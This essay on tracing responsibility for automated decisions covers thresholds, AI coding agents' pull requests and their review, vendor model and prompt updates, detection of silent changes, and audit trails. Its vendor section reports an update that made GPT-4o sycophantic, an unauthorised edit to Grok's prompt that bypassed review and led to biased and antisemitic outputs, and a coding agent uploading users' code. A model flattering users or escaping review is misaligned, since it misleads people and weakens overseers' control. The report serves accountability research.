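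A *self-adjusting threshold* is one that software changes to meet a target. Suppose handlers can review 4,000 claims a week and the insurer normally receives 20,000. The software sets the threshold at 0.90, which sends the lowest-scoring 20% to review. After a storm, 40,000 claims arrive in a week. Handlers can now review only the lowest-scoring 10%, so the software lowers the threshold to, say, 0.82. The 4,000 claims with scores between 0.82 and 0.90 go without the review they would have had in a normal week.

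Some companies also automate their experiments. In an ordinary A/B test, two groups of users get different versions and a person picks the winner. Guo and colleagues report that about 41% of the parameters in Meta's mobile system are used for such tests. A method called a *multi-armed bandit* makes the choice automatically, gradually sending more users to whichever version is doing better on a chosen measure.

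The insurer might test two claim forms this way to lower its average payout. Suppose the longer form also asks for photographs, and 6% of customers give up on it. If claims average €1,000 and abandoned claims count as zero, the longer form would lower the average to €940. The software would then send that form to more and more customers because people with valid claims were abandoning them.

With *automatic prompt optimization*, a language model writes new versions of a system prompt. A program tests each version on past cases with known answers, keeps the best and prompts the model for further variations. The sentence telling the insurer's model to treat undated repair estimates as missing could enter the prompt this way without any employee having thought of it. The program might keep it because it made the insurer's model agree slightly more often with handlers' past decisions.

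Meta also uses automatic tuning. Its mobile system adjusts how much data an app loads in advance, depending on the battery and the network, using a statistical method that learns which settings work best. This adjustment is mostly operational, but another setting comes closer to a decision about a person. When someone fails to log in and a model predicts that more password attempts won't help, the app sends a one-time code by text message. The system stores this choice as a setting for that user, so the configuration change and the case decision are nearly the same thing.

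### Whether the person who set the objective is the author

The head of claims arguably set the 0.82 threshold by telling the software to send 4,000 claims a week to review. Once that target is fixed, the number of claims and their scores determine the threshold. The head of claims could have worked out in advance how a storm would affect the threshold, set a minimum of 0.88 and let the review queue grow. This fits Sunstein's account of delegation, since the head of claims did a little thinking beforehand and left the rest to the software.

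It is harder to say who was responsible for the prompt's wording. Whoever asked for better agreement with past decisions did not ask for a rule about undated estimates. Thousands of other sentences might have met that objective equally well, and some would have been better for customers. Nobody chose this sentence, so it would be misleading to name that person as its author. But somebody did decide to install whatever prompt scored best, and treating the sentence as having no author would let an organization avoid responsibility by automating its edits.

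The claim form falls in between. The manager probably never meant to discourage valid claims, but if the only goal is to lower the average payout, refusing or losing claims is an obvious way to reach it. The manager could have foreseen that and should answer for it.

How predictable the result was therefore seems a better guide than whether a person typed the value. A useful record would list the software as the source of the new value and the manager as the person who set the objective and the permitted range. It should also include the date someone last reviewed the objective, because in 2026 the software may still be adjusting the threshold to meet a target set in 2019 by someone who has since left.

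### AI agents that propose changes

Besides tuning a number within a range, an AI agent can read a request, decide which files to edit, write the code or the prompt, and submit the result. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that works on the models that rank ads. It proposes changes based on past experiments and published research, runs the training jobs, and uses the results to plan what to try next, in a process that can last for weeks.

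Before the agent starts, an engineer approves its plan and its budget for computing time. The agent may then adjust the plan within preset limits without further approval. People also give final approval before a launch. Meta reports that three engineers produced proposals for eight models with the agent's help, and that each model previously needed two engineers. By these figures, each engineer now covers more than five times as many models.

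These changes can alter which ads billions of people see. A related agent, described in Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on different chips. Unlike the first agent, it is not meant to change outcomes for users. If its code is correct, the ads should stay essentially the same and ranking them should take less computing.

Companies rarely publish data on how many changes agents make to internal systems, so most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Contributors there submit a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The AIDev dataset, which researchers collected in 2025, contains more than 932,000 pull requests, nearly all from AI agents. About 33,600 of these pull requests went to projects with at least 100 stars from users, and maintainers merged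 roughly seven in ten of those.

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared five agents and found that merge rates and reviewers' responses differed notably between them. They also found that each agent describes its work in its own way, and that these styles are associated with different outcomes. Agents may also get different kinds of tasks, so a higher merge rate does not necessarily mean better code.

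### How much review people give them

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of requests to these more popular projects. They also compared agents' requests with people's in projects that had both. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
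|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the first column, a person reviewed only about one agent request in six. In the shared projects, however, people reviewed agents' work almost exactly as often as other people's, so much of the 61% seems to depend on which projects use agents. In a small project, one developer may instruct an agent, read the result and merge it without leaving a comment, and the data would show no review.

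The content of the reviews differed more. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Duma and colleagues put nearly all other comments in one category, which includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so their count can't show how much thought went into a review.

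Newer data suggest that review has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people. Part of the difference from the 61% comes from the method, because this study calculated a rate for each public project and then combined the rates so that the largest projects would not dominate. If one project left all 900 of its requests unreviewed and nine others each reviewed all ten of theirs, the pooled rate would be 91%, but the average project's rate would be 10%.

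The same study found that projects choose which agent changes to review. Among projects that merged some requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were not reviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like a sensible way to ration attention, but maintainers seem to judge risk by the type of code, and they could easily mistake a threshold edit for a minor adjustment.

Quick merges do not prove that reviewers were careless. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, although requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Requests from OpenAI's Codex were merged fastest and drew the fewest comments, perhaps because developers gave it smaller and clearer tasks.

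All of this evidence comes from public software projects, hardly any of which are used to decide insurance claims or benefits. A company may require a review for every change, and it may also give its agents far more access than a volunteer project would.

### Marks of AI authorship

Four kinds of technical mark can help an investigator tell whether an agent wrote a change.

| Mark | What it can show | How it fails |
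|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer, a line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-authored-by" and the agent's name | That an AI tool contributed | The tool never adds it, or someone deletes it while combining commits |
| Agent account | Which account submitted the change | Several tools share one account, or the agent uses a person's login |
| Signed build record | Which version of the code a build system turned into a program, and how | It vouches for the build, not for who wrote the code |
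| Line-level attribution, a file listing which lines came from a person or a model | Which parts an AI tool wrote | Later edits move the lines, or someone pastes in AI text without a label |

Shared accounts are a common problem in the older kind of automation. If the insurer's nightly retraining, its deployment script and its new coding agent all use an account called "claims-service", any of them could have made a change logged under that name. Separate accounts would solve this but would add more passwords and permissions to manage.

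An agent that works under a person's login leaves a more misleading record. If an analyst lets an agent use her account and it lowers the threshold while she is at lunch, the commit lists her as the author. A signed build record would protect the commit's identifier from tampering but wouldn't correct the author's name. Git, the most widely used version-control program, takes that name from settings on the user's own computer and doesn't verify it unless the organization adds other checks.

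Duma and colleagues found missing labels in their own research. AIDev's comparison sample was meant to contain only pull requests by people, but AI agents had created 1,044 of them, nearly one in six. Removing these left 5,574. The researchers searched for bot names and for words such as "Copilot" or "Claude" in the descriptions, then checked each match by hand. An agent's request with no such clue would have stayed in the sample, so the true number may be higher.

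A label can accurately name who made a change without showing whose idea it was. The woman who cut her AI companion's system prompt did so at the companion's suggestion. If an agent types 0.85 because Maria told it to, a trailer naming the agent would be correct, but the agent hardly made the decision.

### Whether the approver owns the change

Many organizations avoid these difficulties by holding the person who approves a change responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. There is a good case for this, because the approver could have refused the change, can explain the decision to a customer or a court, and can lose a job over it, none of which is true of an agent. Managers have long answered for the work of junior programmers for similar reasons. If approvers could blame the agent, they would also have less reason to read what it wrote.

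The objection to quick approvals is that they may add a person's name to the record but almost no judgment. DORA's survey had already given reasons to doubt that approval boards catch faults, and agents increase the number of changes each person has to approve. An engineer at Meta who covers five times as many models as before can't give each one the same attention unless the agent also makes checking easier.

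Research on reviewers' behavior only partly supports the objection. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that reviewers' engagement had the strongest correlation with whether an agent's request was merged. Some people evidently work through these changes with the agent until they are satisfied, though reviewers may also spend more time on requests they already mean to accept. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Haider and Zimmermann that comments on agents' requests most often concern whether the code works correctly. Such comments are useful, but whether the code works is a different question from whether the organization should make the change.

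It is reasonable to hold the approver responsible for letting a change through, but less reasonable to treat the approval as evidence that the approver made the choice. A record could separate approving a change from choosing it, as a later section on crediting changes explains. The approver's responsibility also depends on what the agent's request contained. Suppose the head of claims has 40 requests to approve in a morning, and one of them changes 0.90 to 0.85. Two minutes is plenty of time to check that the number is valid, but the request doesn't show that 80,000 claims a year will skip review. If the agent had to put that figure at the top of its request, two minutes might be enough to refuse the change or ask why.

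## Model updates and prompt changes made by vendors, 2023 to 2026

The head of claims could have refused the agent's request. But if the insurer rents the language model that reads its customers' repair estimates, the vendor will make some changes on its own servers, and no one at the insurer will be asked to approve them.

### Pinned versions and aliases

When an organization rents a model, the vendor usually keeps the model, and the organization's software sends each document to the vendor's *API*, an interface through which one program uses another, and gets text back. Each request names either a *pinned version*, which is one fixed model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or an *alias*, such as gpt-4o, which the vendor can point to a different model. With an alias, the organization gets improvements without doing any work, but the model that processes its documents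 may change from one day to the next.

Pinning a model version works only until the vendor retires it. According to Private DevOps, Microsoft set October 1, 2026 as the retirement date for two GPT-4o versions that many businesses still used. After that date, software that called them would get an error.

A vendor can also withdraw a model with very little warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored them on July 1. *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces the notice about these events from Claude's system prompt. During the suspension, customers that had pinned either model had to switch to another or wait.

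### Who chooses the next model

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A customer creates a *deployment* and gives it a name, such as "claims-reader", which the customer's software uses to call it. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three upgrade options for standard deployments.

| Setting | When the model changes | Who chooses the new version |
|---|---|---|
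| Upgrade when there is a new default | Within two weeks after Microsoft changes the default version | Microsoft |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | On the retirement date, unless the customer switches earlier | Microsoft, unless the customer switches earlier |
| No automatic upgrade | When the customer changes it; otherwise the deployment stops working on the retirement date | The customer |

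If the insurer leaves automatic upgrades on, Microsoft may choose which model reads the claims. Otherwise, one of its own employees has to choose the next model before a deadline.

The field can also be empty, which Microsoft treats as an instruction to upgrade on expiry. An insurer that never considered the question therefore leaves the choice to Microsoft unless someone intervenes before the retirement date. Customers have even less control over preview models, because Microsoft upgrades every deployment of them.

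Microsoft announces a new default version at least two weeks ahead and advises customers to test it. That could be enough time for an insurer to try the new version on old claims. Customers can also switch back to the previous major version until it is retired. But Microsoft emails its retirement notices to the owners and contributors of the cloud subscription, who are more likely to be engineers than claims managers.

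The insurer's code repository would contain no trace of an automatic upgrade, since the software still calls "claims-reader". Azure's deployment record has fields for who created the deployment and who last modified it. A customer named Daniel posted one of these records on Microsoft's support forum because his model was due for retirement and he could find nothing to upgrade to. His deployment was set to upgrade when a new default became available, so whoever accepted that policy couldn't have known which models would follow. The same user ID had created and last modified the deployment on April 22, 2025.

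Larger customers can reserve computing capacity and choose when to migrate to a new model. Microsoft then moves their requests to it over 20 to 30 minutes under the same deployment name. During that time, two claims that arrive together could go to different models.

### What can change behind a pinned name

A pinned version is supposed to keep the same *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. The model's answers also depend on other parts of the vendor's system.

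| Part | Example of a change | What a business customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor retrains the model, or stores its numbers less precisely to save money | A new version name, if the vendor gives it one |
| System prompt | The vendor adds a standing instruction | The customer's own prompt, but seldom any text the vendor adds |
| Safety filter | A separate program blocks more requests | Refusals and error messages, but not the filter's threshold |
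| Routing | The vendor sends simple requests to a cheaper model | Sometimes the name of the model that answered |
| Serving software | The vendor runs the model on different chips or with new code | Usually only a difference in speed |

Customers may not realize that the vendor adds its own text to the prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, notes that xAI adds a prefix prompt when businesses use its Grok models through the API. If the insurer used Grok this way, the model would receive xAI's text as well as the insurer's instruction about undated estimates.

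Serving software can affect a model's answers as much as the weights do. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks.

A vendor can change how a program behaves on a customer's computer without sending an update. In July 2026 a security researcher showed that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading users' entire code repositories. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that xAI stopped the uploads by changing one setting on its servers, and could in theory restart them the same way. An administrator could not have detected this change by comparing the program's version numbers before and after.

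### The unauthorized edit to Grok

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The comments stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

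xAI then published a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. someone had changed Grok's prompt on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The edit violated company policy, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the edit or explain how it got past review. Even the time is slightly uncertain, because xAI labeled it Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time.

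A log that records the time of a change would normally also record the account that made it, so xAI probably knew more than it published. There can be good reasons to withhold an employee's name, such as the risk of harassment, but xAI could have given the person's role. That would have shown whether a junior engineer or a senior manager had bypassed the review.

xAI had already blamed an employee for a similar edit in February. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed this to a change that nobody had approved. After the May incident xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team and further checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began publishing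 Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could see each change.

### Whether the published prompts stayed current

The public copy was incomplete within two months. On the evening of July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, which brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

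xAI found the lines responsible through *ablations*, tests that remove parts of a prompt to see what difference each makes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's list, which includes an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In another post, Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this text appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended doing it automatically. A review that covered only edits to the prompt file might also have missed the problem, because the old instructions came back through a code update.

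In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described xAI's prompt releases as regular. Of the eight companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. But in a September 2026 copy of the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, the last update to the prompts is dated November 18, 2025, while several of the company's other projects had updates that month. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of AI companies' prompts, lists Grok 4.2, a model in use by April 2026. It is more likely that the public copy fell out of date than that xAI kept exactly the same prompts for ten months, even for a new model.

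In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. The published prompts cover Claude's website and mobile apps but not the API, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Willison has converted them into a version history, with made-up commit dates, so that readers can see which sentences Anthropic added or removed from one prompt to the next. The history doesn't show who at the company wanted the changes.

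### How OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o

Unlike the Grok edit, OpenAI's update of April 2025 went through the approval process. The new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

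OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. To train such an update, the company has the model write answers, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. ICE's two scoring edits of January 2014 had also mattered mainly in combination.

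Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI weighed those testers' impressions against the good results and decided to release the update.

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a regular user could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version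 then.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems in a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a launch.

OpenAI's account covers the evidence, the dissent and the reason for going ahead, which is more than most change records in earlier sections contain. But OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch the model", so an outsider can't tell who overruled the testers or how senior that person was. OpenAI also wrote the account after a public failure. Companies rarely explain updates that go well, so much less is known about how they approve those.

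In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a change log before each update and a way to defer or decline the update.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

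On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks about a task, from high to medium. At the high setting Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change inside the program but reversed it on April 7 after users said they would rather wait for better work.

The next change, on March 26, had a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program went on deleting it at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier edits. The code had passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

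On April 16 Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, including a 100-word cap on most final answers. It had tested the wording for several weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the limits on April 20.

Because these changes reached different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Many of Anthropic's own staff were also using a different build of the program. InfoQ (2026) reports on Stella Laurenzo's outside analysis of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted to editing code straight away instead of studying it first. Anthropic's report does not confirm everything she found, but the symptoms match closely.

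Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says it has built tools that make such changes easier to audit.

### How a customer can detect a silent change

The simplest way to detect an update is to ask the model the same questions regularly. The insurer could keep 100 old repair estimates and submit them every week. If an update changed how the model reads 2% of estimates, a random set of 100 would have about a 13% chance of including none of the affected ones. A set of 500 would almost always include at least one. A single different answer would not prove that the model had been updated, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different days.

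Frequent testing also gets expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that hourly checks with 100 algebra questions would cost $332 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A public project they mention tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An influential 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou also relied on test questions, but it compared versions that were openly different, so it is not evidence of silent changes.

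Chauvin and colleagues use a cheaper signal, the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. If the probability of the most likely token fell from 30% yesterday to 27% today, the text might be identical, but the probabilities would show the change.

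These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because vendors process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compare the average of several answers from before a possible change with the average of several from after it. They then randomly reassign the answers to the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

The method was tried on 290 altered copies of five small models. The score in the table is the probability that a test rates an altered model as more different from the original than a second sample from the original. Guessing would score 0.5.

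| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models. An *endpoint* is one model offered by one vendor. Only 23% of the working endpoints returned probabilities. For the rest, the researchers developed a method that needs only the text.

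They look for prompts where the model gives two possible next tokens nearly equal internal scores. The chance that it picks token A over token B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where *d* is A's score minus B's and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. When the scores are tied, *d* is zero and each token appears half the time.

If an update raises A's score by 0.01, the chance of A at a temperature of 1 rises only from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces A. If A had already been ahead by a full point, it would have been chosen practically every time at this temperature before and after the update, and the update would have gone unnoticed.

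The researchers find suitable prompts by sending short random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each as a baseline. Each later check uses five prompts, sent three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 1 in 1,024. Hourly checks would still produce about nine such false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait and see whether a change lasts.

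In tests on altered models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.88 and cost $67.

### What outside monitoring has found

The token-probability study monitored 189 endpoints from ten vendors for more than four months in 2025. It identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Thirty-four affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. The study detected none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

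The text-only method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The study used cheaper endpoints and a different definition of a change, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Together AI's own change log confirms one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the vendor redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice as large. The name customers had used to request a specific version in effect became an alias for another model.

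Most of the other detections have no such confirmation. The tests also can't distinguish new weights from new chips, and they don't measure the effect on anyone's cases. After an update, a model might answer "x" differently but read every repair estimate as before. A new safety filter that blocks descriptions of house fires would probably not change the answer to "x".

Dishonest vendors would be harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers vendors that recognize test questions or secretly send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a vendor diverted 5% of requests at random, 15 test requests would all reach the advertised model about 46% of the time. To make tests harder to recognize, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.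 Customers can't make this comparison if the model's weights are secret.

A vendor can save its customers much of the work of detecting changes by attaching a configuration identifier to each answer. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint" that is meant to change when the company alters the system that runs the model. An insurer, for example, could store the fingerprint with each claim at almost no cost. The fingerprint doesn't show what changed, and customers have to trust the vendor to update it.

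### Why vendors disclose so little

When Chauvin and colleagues asked four vendors about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Vendors have some good reasons not to disclose the details of every change. Knowing the exact wording of a prompt or the settings of a safety filter can help people get around them. A competitor could copy a prompt that took months to refine. Engineers also adjust serving software constantly, and customers would soon stop reading the notices if they received one for every adjustment.

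Customers can reply that they don't need the prompt's wording. If the insurer knew the date of the change, which part of the system changed and the new version identifier, it could run its 500 test estimates that day. Secrecy also doesn't seem essential for every prompt, since Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products. Willison quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see them.

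If researchers detect only one or two changes per endpoint a year, a notice for each would hardly overwhelm anyone, which also weakens the argument that changes are too frequent to announce. Their methods probably miss some changes, though. A vendor could reasonably announce only the changes that affect answers, but it may misjudge which ones do, as OpenAI did when it expected its April update to be subtle.

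### When a customer accepts updates by default

Suppose the insurer's Azure deployment upgrades automatically. Microsoft makes a new version the default on March 2, and "claims-reader" switches to it on March 12. The new model treats "approx. €900" as a missing amount, and 3,000 customers get a letter asking for a figure they have already given.

OpenAI made the model, and Microsoft chose it as the default and installed it. Nobody at the insurer approved that version, but someone there, perhaps an engineer setting up a trial two years earlier, had accepted every future version in advance. ITIL's standard changes are also approved in advance, but with those the insurer would know what kind of change it had approved.

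Microsoft could fairly answer that the insurer had two weeks' notice and could have tested the new version, opted out or switched back. Microsoft also had no way of knowing that the insurer's customers write "approx." on their estimates. This argument is strong if the insurer chose automatic upgrades deliberately, but weaker if the field was empty because nobody had thought about it. Opting out is also only temporary, since Microsoft eventually retires every version.

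Vendors also know that most people leave defaults alone, so a vendor that picks a default is effectively choosing for many of its customers. After Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to medium, it added reminders and made the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. Businesses with their own engineers may pay more attention to defaults than individual users do.

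In the insurer's case, it seems fair to attribute the choice of model to Microsoft and the decision to accept it untested to whoever set or neglected the upgrade policy. The insurer remains responsible for the letters because it decided to let a vendor's model read its claims. ChatGPT users had no upgrade setting in April 2025. They could stop using the product but couldn't keep the previous version, so the decision to change it was OpenAI's alone.

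## Linking each case to the version that decided it

Whether a vendor or an employee changed a system, someone may later have to trace a single case back to that change. Suppose an auditor at the insurer is investigating a €1,900 water damage claim that the software paid without review on March 14 and that turned out to be false. To find out who decided that such claims could skip review, the auditor needs five records, each leading to the next.

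| Record | Where the auditor finds it | Sample content |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claims system | Claim 481207, score 0.87, paid automatically on March 14 |
| Version stamp | Decision log | Rule revision 7c1e90a |
| Change record | Code repository | Commit 7c1e90a, March 9: threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 |
| Author and approver | Commit and linked ticket | An analyst wrote the change, the head of claims approved it |
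| Stated reason | Ticket | "Review queue has reached six weeks" |

Without the version stamp, the auditor could see what happened to the claim and read every past version of the rule, but would have to guess which version the software had used.

### What a policy engine records

A *policy engine* is a program that other software calls to get decisions based on written rules. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the log of one open-source engine. An entry contains a unique decision ID, the facts of the case, the result, the time and the revision of the rules then in force. The entry for the false claim would include the score of 0.87, the result "pay" and revision 7c1e90a.

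The engine downloads its rules in packages called bundles. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the revision comes from a text field in an optional file inside the bundle. A team can put any text in this field. In one example, it holds a Git commit hash, the identifier of a saved edit, which would take an auditor straight to the change. The revision in the sample log entry decodes to a catalog name and the number 4071, which is useless without the catalog.

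A revision also covers the whole bundle. If someone had corrected an unrelated rule on March 11, the claim would carry that day's revision, and the auditor would have to search earlier edits for the one that changed the threshold. Logging the IDs of the rules that the engine applied can shorten the search.

The threshold may be stored outside the bundle. Open Policy Agent lets teams load some data separately, and a threshold loaded that way could change while the bundle's revision stayed the same. Auditors who rely on a program's compilation date have the same problem when tables of rates can change without the program being recompiled.

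### Why a date is not enough

If the log has no stamp, the auditor can look up which version was current on March 14. This works when a company changes a rule rarely and everywhere at once, but servers can update at different times. Open Policy Agent keeps using its existing bundle if a new one fails a signature check, and it can start from a saved bundle if it can't reach the server that supplies new ones. Days after the repository shows 0.85, one machine could therefore still be applying 0.90, as Knight Capital's eighth server ran old code.

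Linking a case to the right version is harder when the decision applies to an earlier date. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, advises that systems should be able to keep and run earlier versions of their rules where the law requires it. Suppose an income limit rises on April 1, and in June an agency decides whether someone qualified for a benefit in February. The software has to apply February's limit, so an auditor who looked up the rule in force in June would find the wrong one.

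When two versions run side by side, the date of a case also doesn't show which one decided it. A *feature flag* is a switch that lets staff turn on a setting for some cases without releasing new software. The insurer might use one to try the 0.85 threshold on half of its claims, so two claims that arrive in the same minute could have different thresholds.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, part of a project that defines common formats for software logs, describes an event that would tell them apart. For claim 481207, it might contain the flag's name ("autopay-threshold"), the variant served ("relaxed"), the claim number, version 14 of the flag's settings, and the reason code "split", meaning random assignment. Other codes mark a fallback to a preset value or a value that may be out of date. The codes show how the software arrived at a value, but not why the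 company wanted to try 0.85.

The format, which is still in development, gives the variant's name priority over its value, partly because values can be long or private. If staff later redefine "relaxed" as 0.80, new events will look the same as old ones unless they include the version number, which the format recommends but does not require.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists one field for the language model a customer requested and another for the model that produced the response, so a log can show which model an alias referred to. The list has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version. An organization could instead log the full system prompt or add its own version number.

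### An audit trail that includes approvals

A decision log links a claim to a rule but not to the people responsible for the rule. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail that records technical changes and human approvals in the same time-ordered log. Small programs called emitters capture events from the tools that train, install and run a model. These events go into a store that accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. Auditors can search the store, check it and export parts of it.

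| Event type | What it records | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| ServingConfigChanged | A change to the settings of a running model | Prompt version 32 replaces version 31 |
| Approval | A person's permission, with its scope | The head of claims approves version 32 for home insurance only |
| RiskWaiver | A temporary or limited exception to a normal control | The head of claims skips the usual test on old estimates until March 31 |
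| Attestation | A person's statement that something is true | An analyst states that the test data contain no customer names |

The design has about a dozen more types, for events such as the start of training, a wider rollout or an incident. All share a core set of fields: an event ID, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, data set and deployment, free-form details, and two *hashes* that protect the entry against tampering. A signature is optional. Approvals, waivers and attestations also have fields for the person responsible, a reason or statement, the scope, any conditions, and references to evidence such as tickets.

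An industry or regulator could add requirements in what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile. A profile for high-risk systems might require approval before any deployment. That would be stricter than most of the laws described earlier, which require a record but leave its form to the company.

To investigate a letter about an undated estimate, the insurer could select all events for that deployment and read back from the day of the letter. The last ServingConfigChanged event would identify the prompt, and the matching approval would name the head of claims. This method again depends on dates, because the core fields include neither a case number nor the configuration that handled the case. The insurer could record both in the free-form details.

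Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library as a prototype of part of the design. With a few extra lines in a training script, it can log the training run. Another component can log hashes of the requests sent to a model and of its answers. Risk and compliance staff can enter approvals, waivers and attestations in the same log without changing the application's code.

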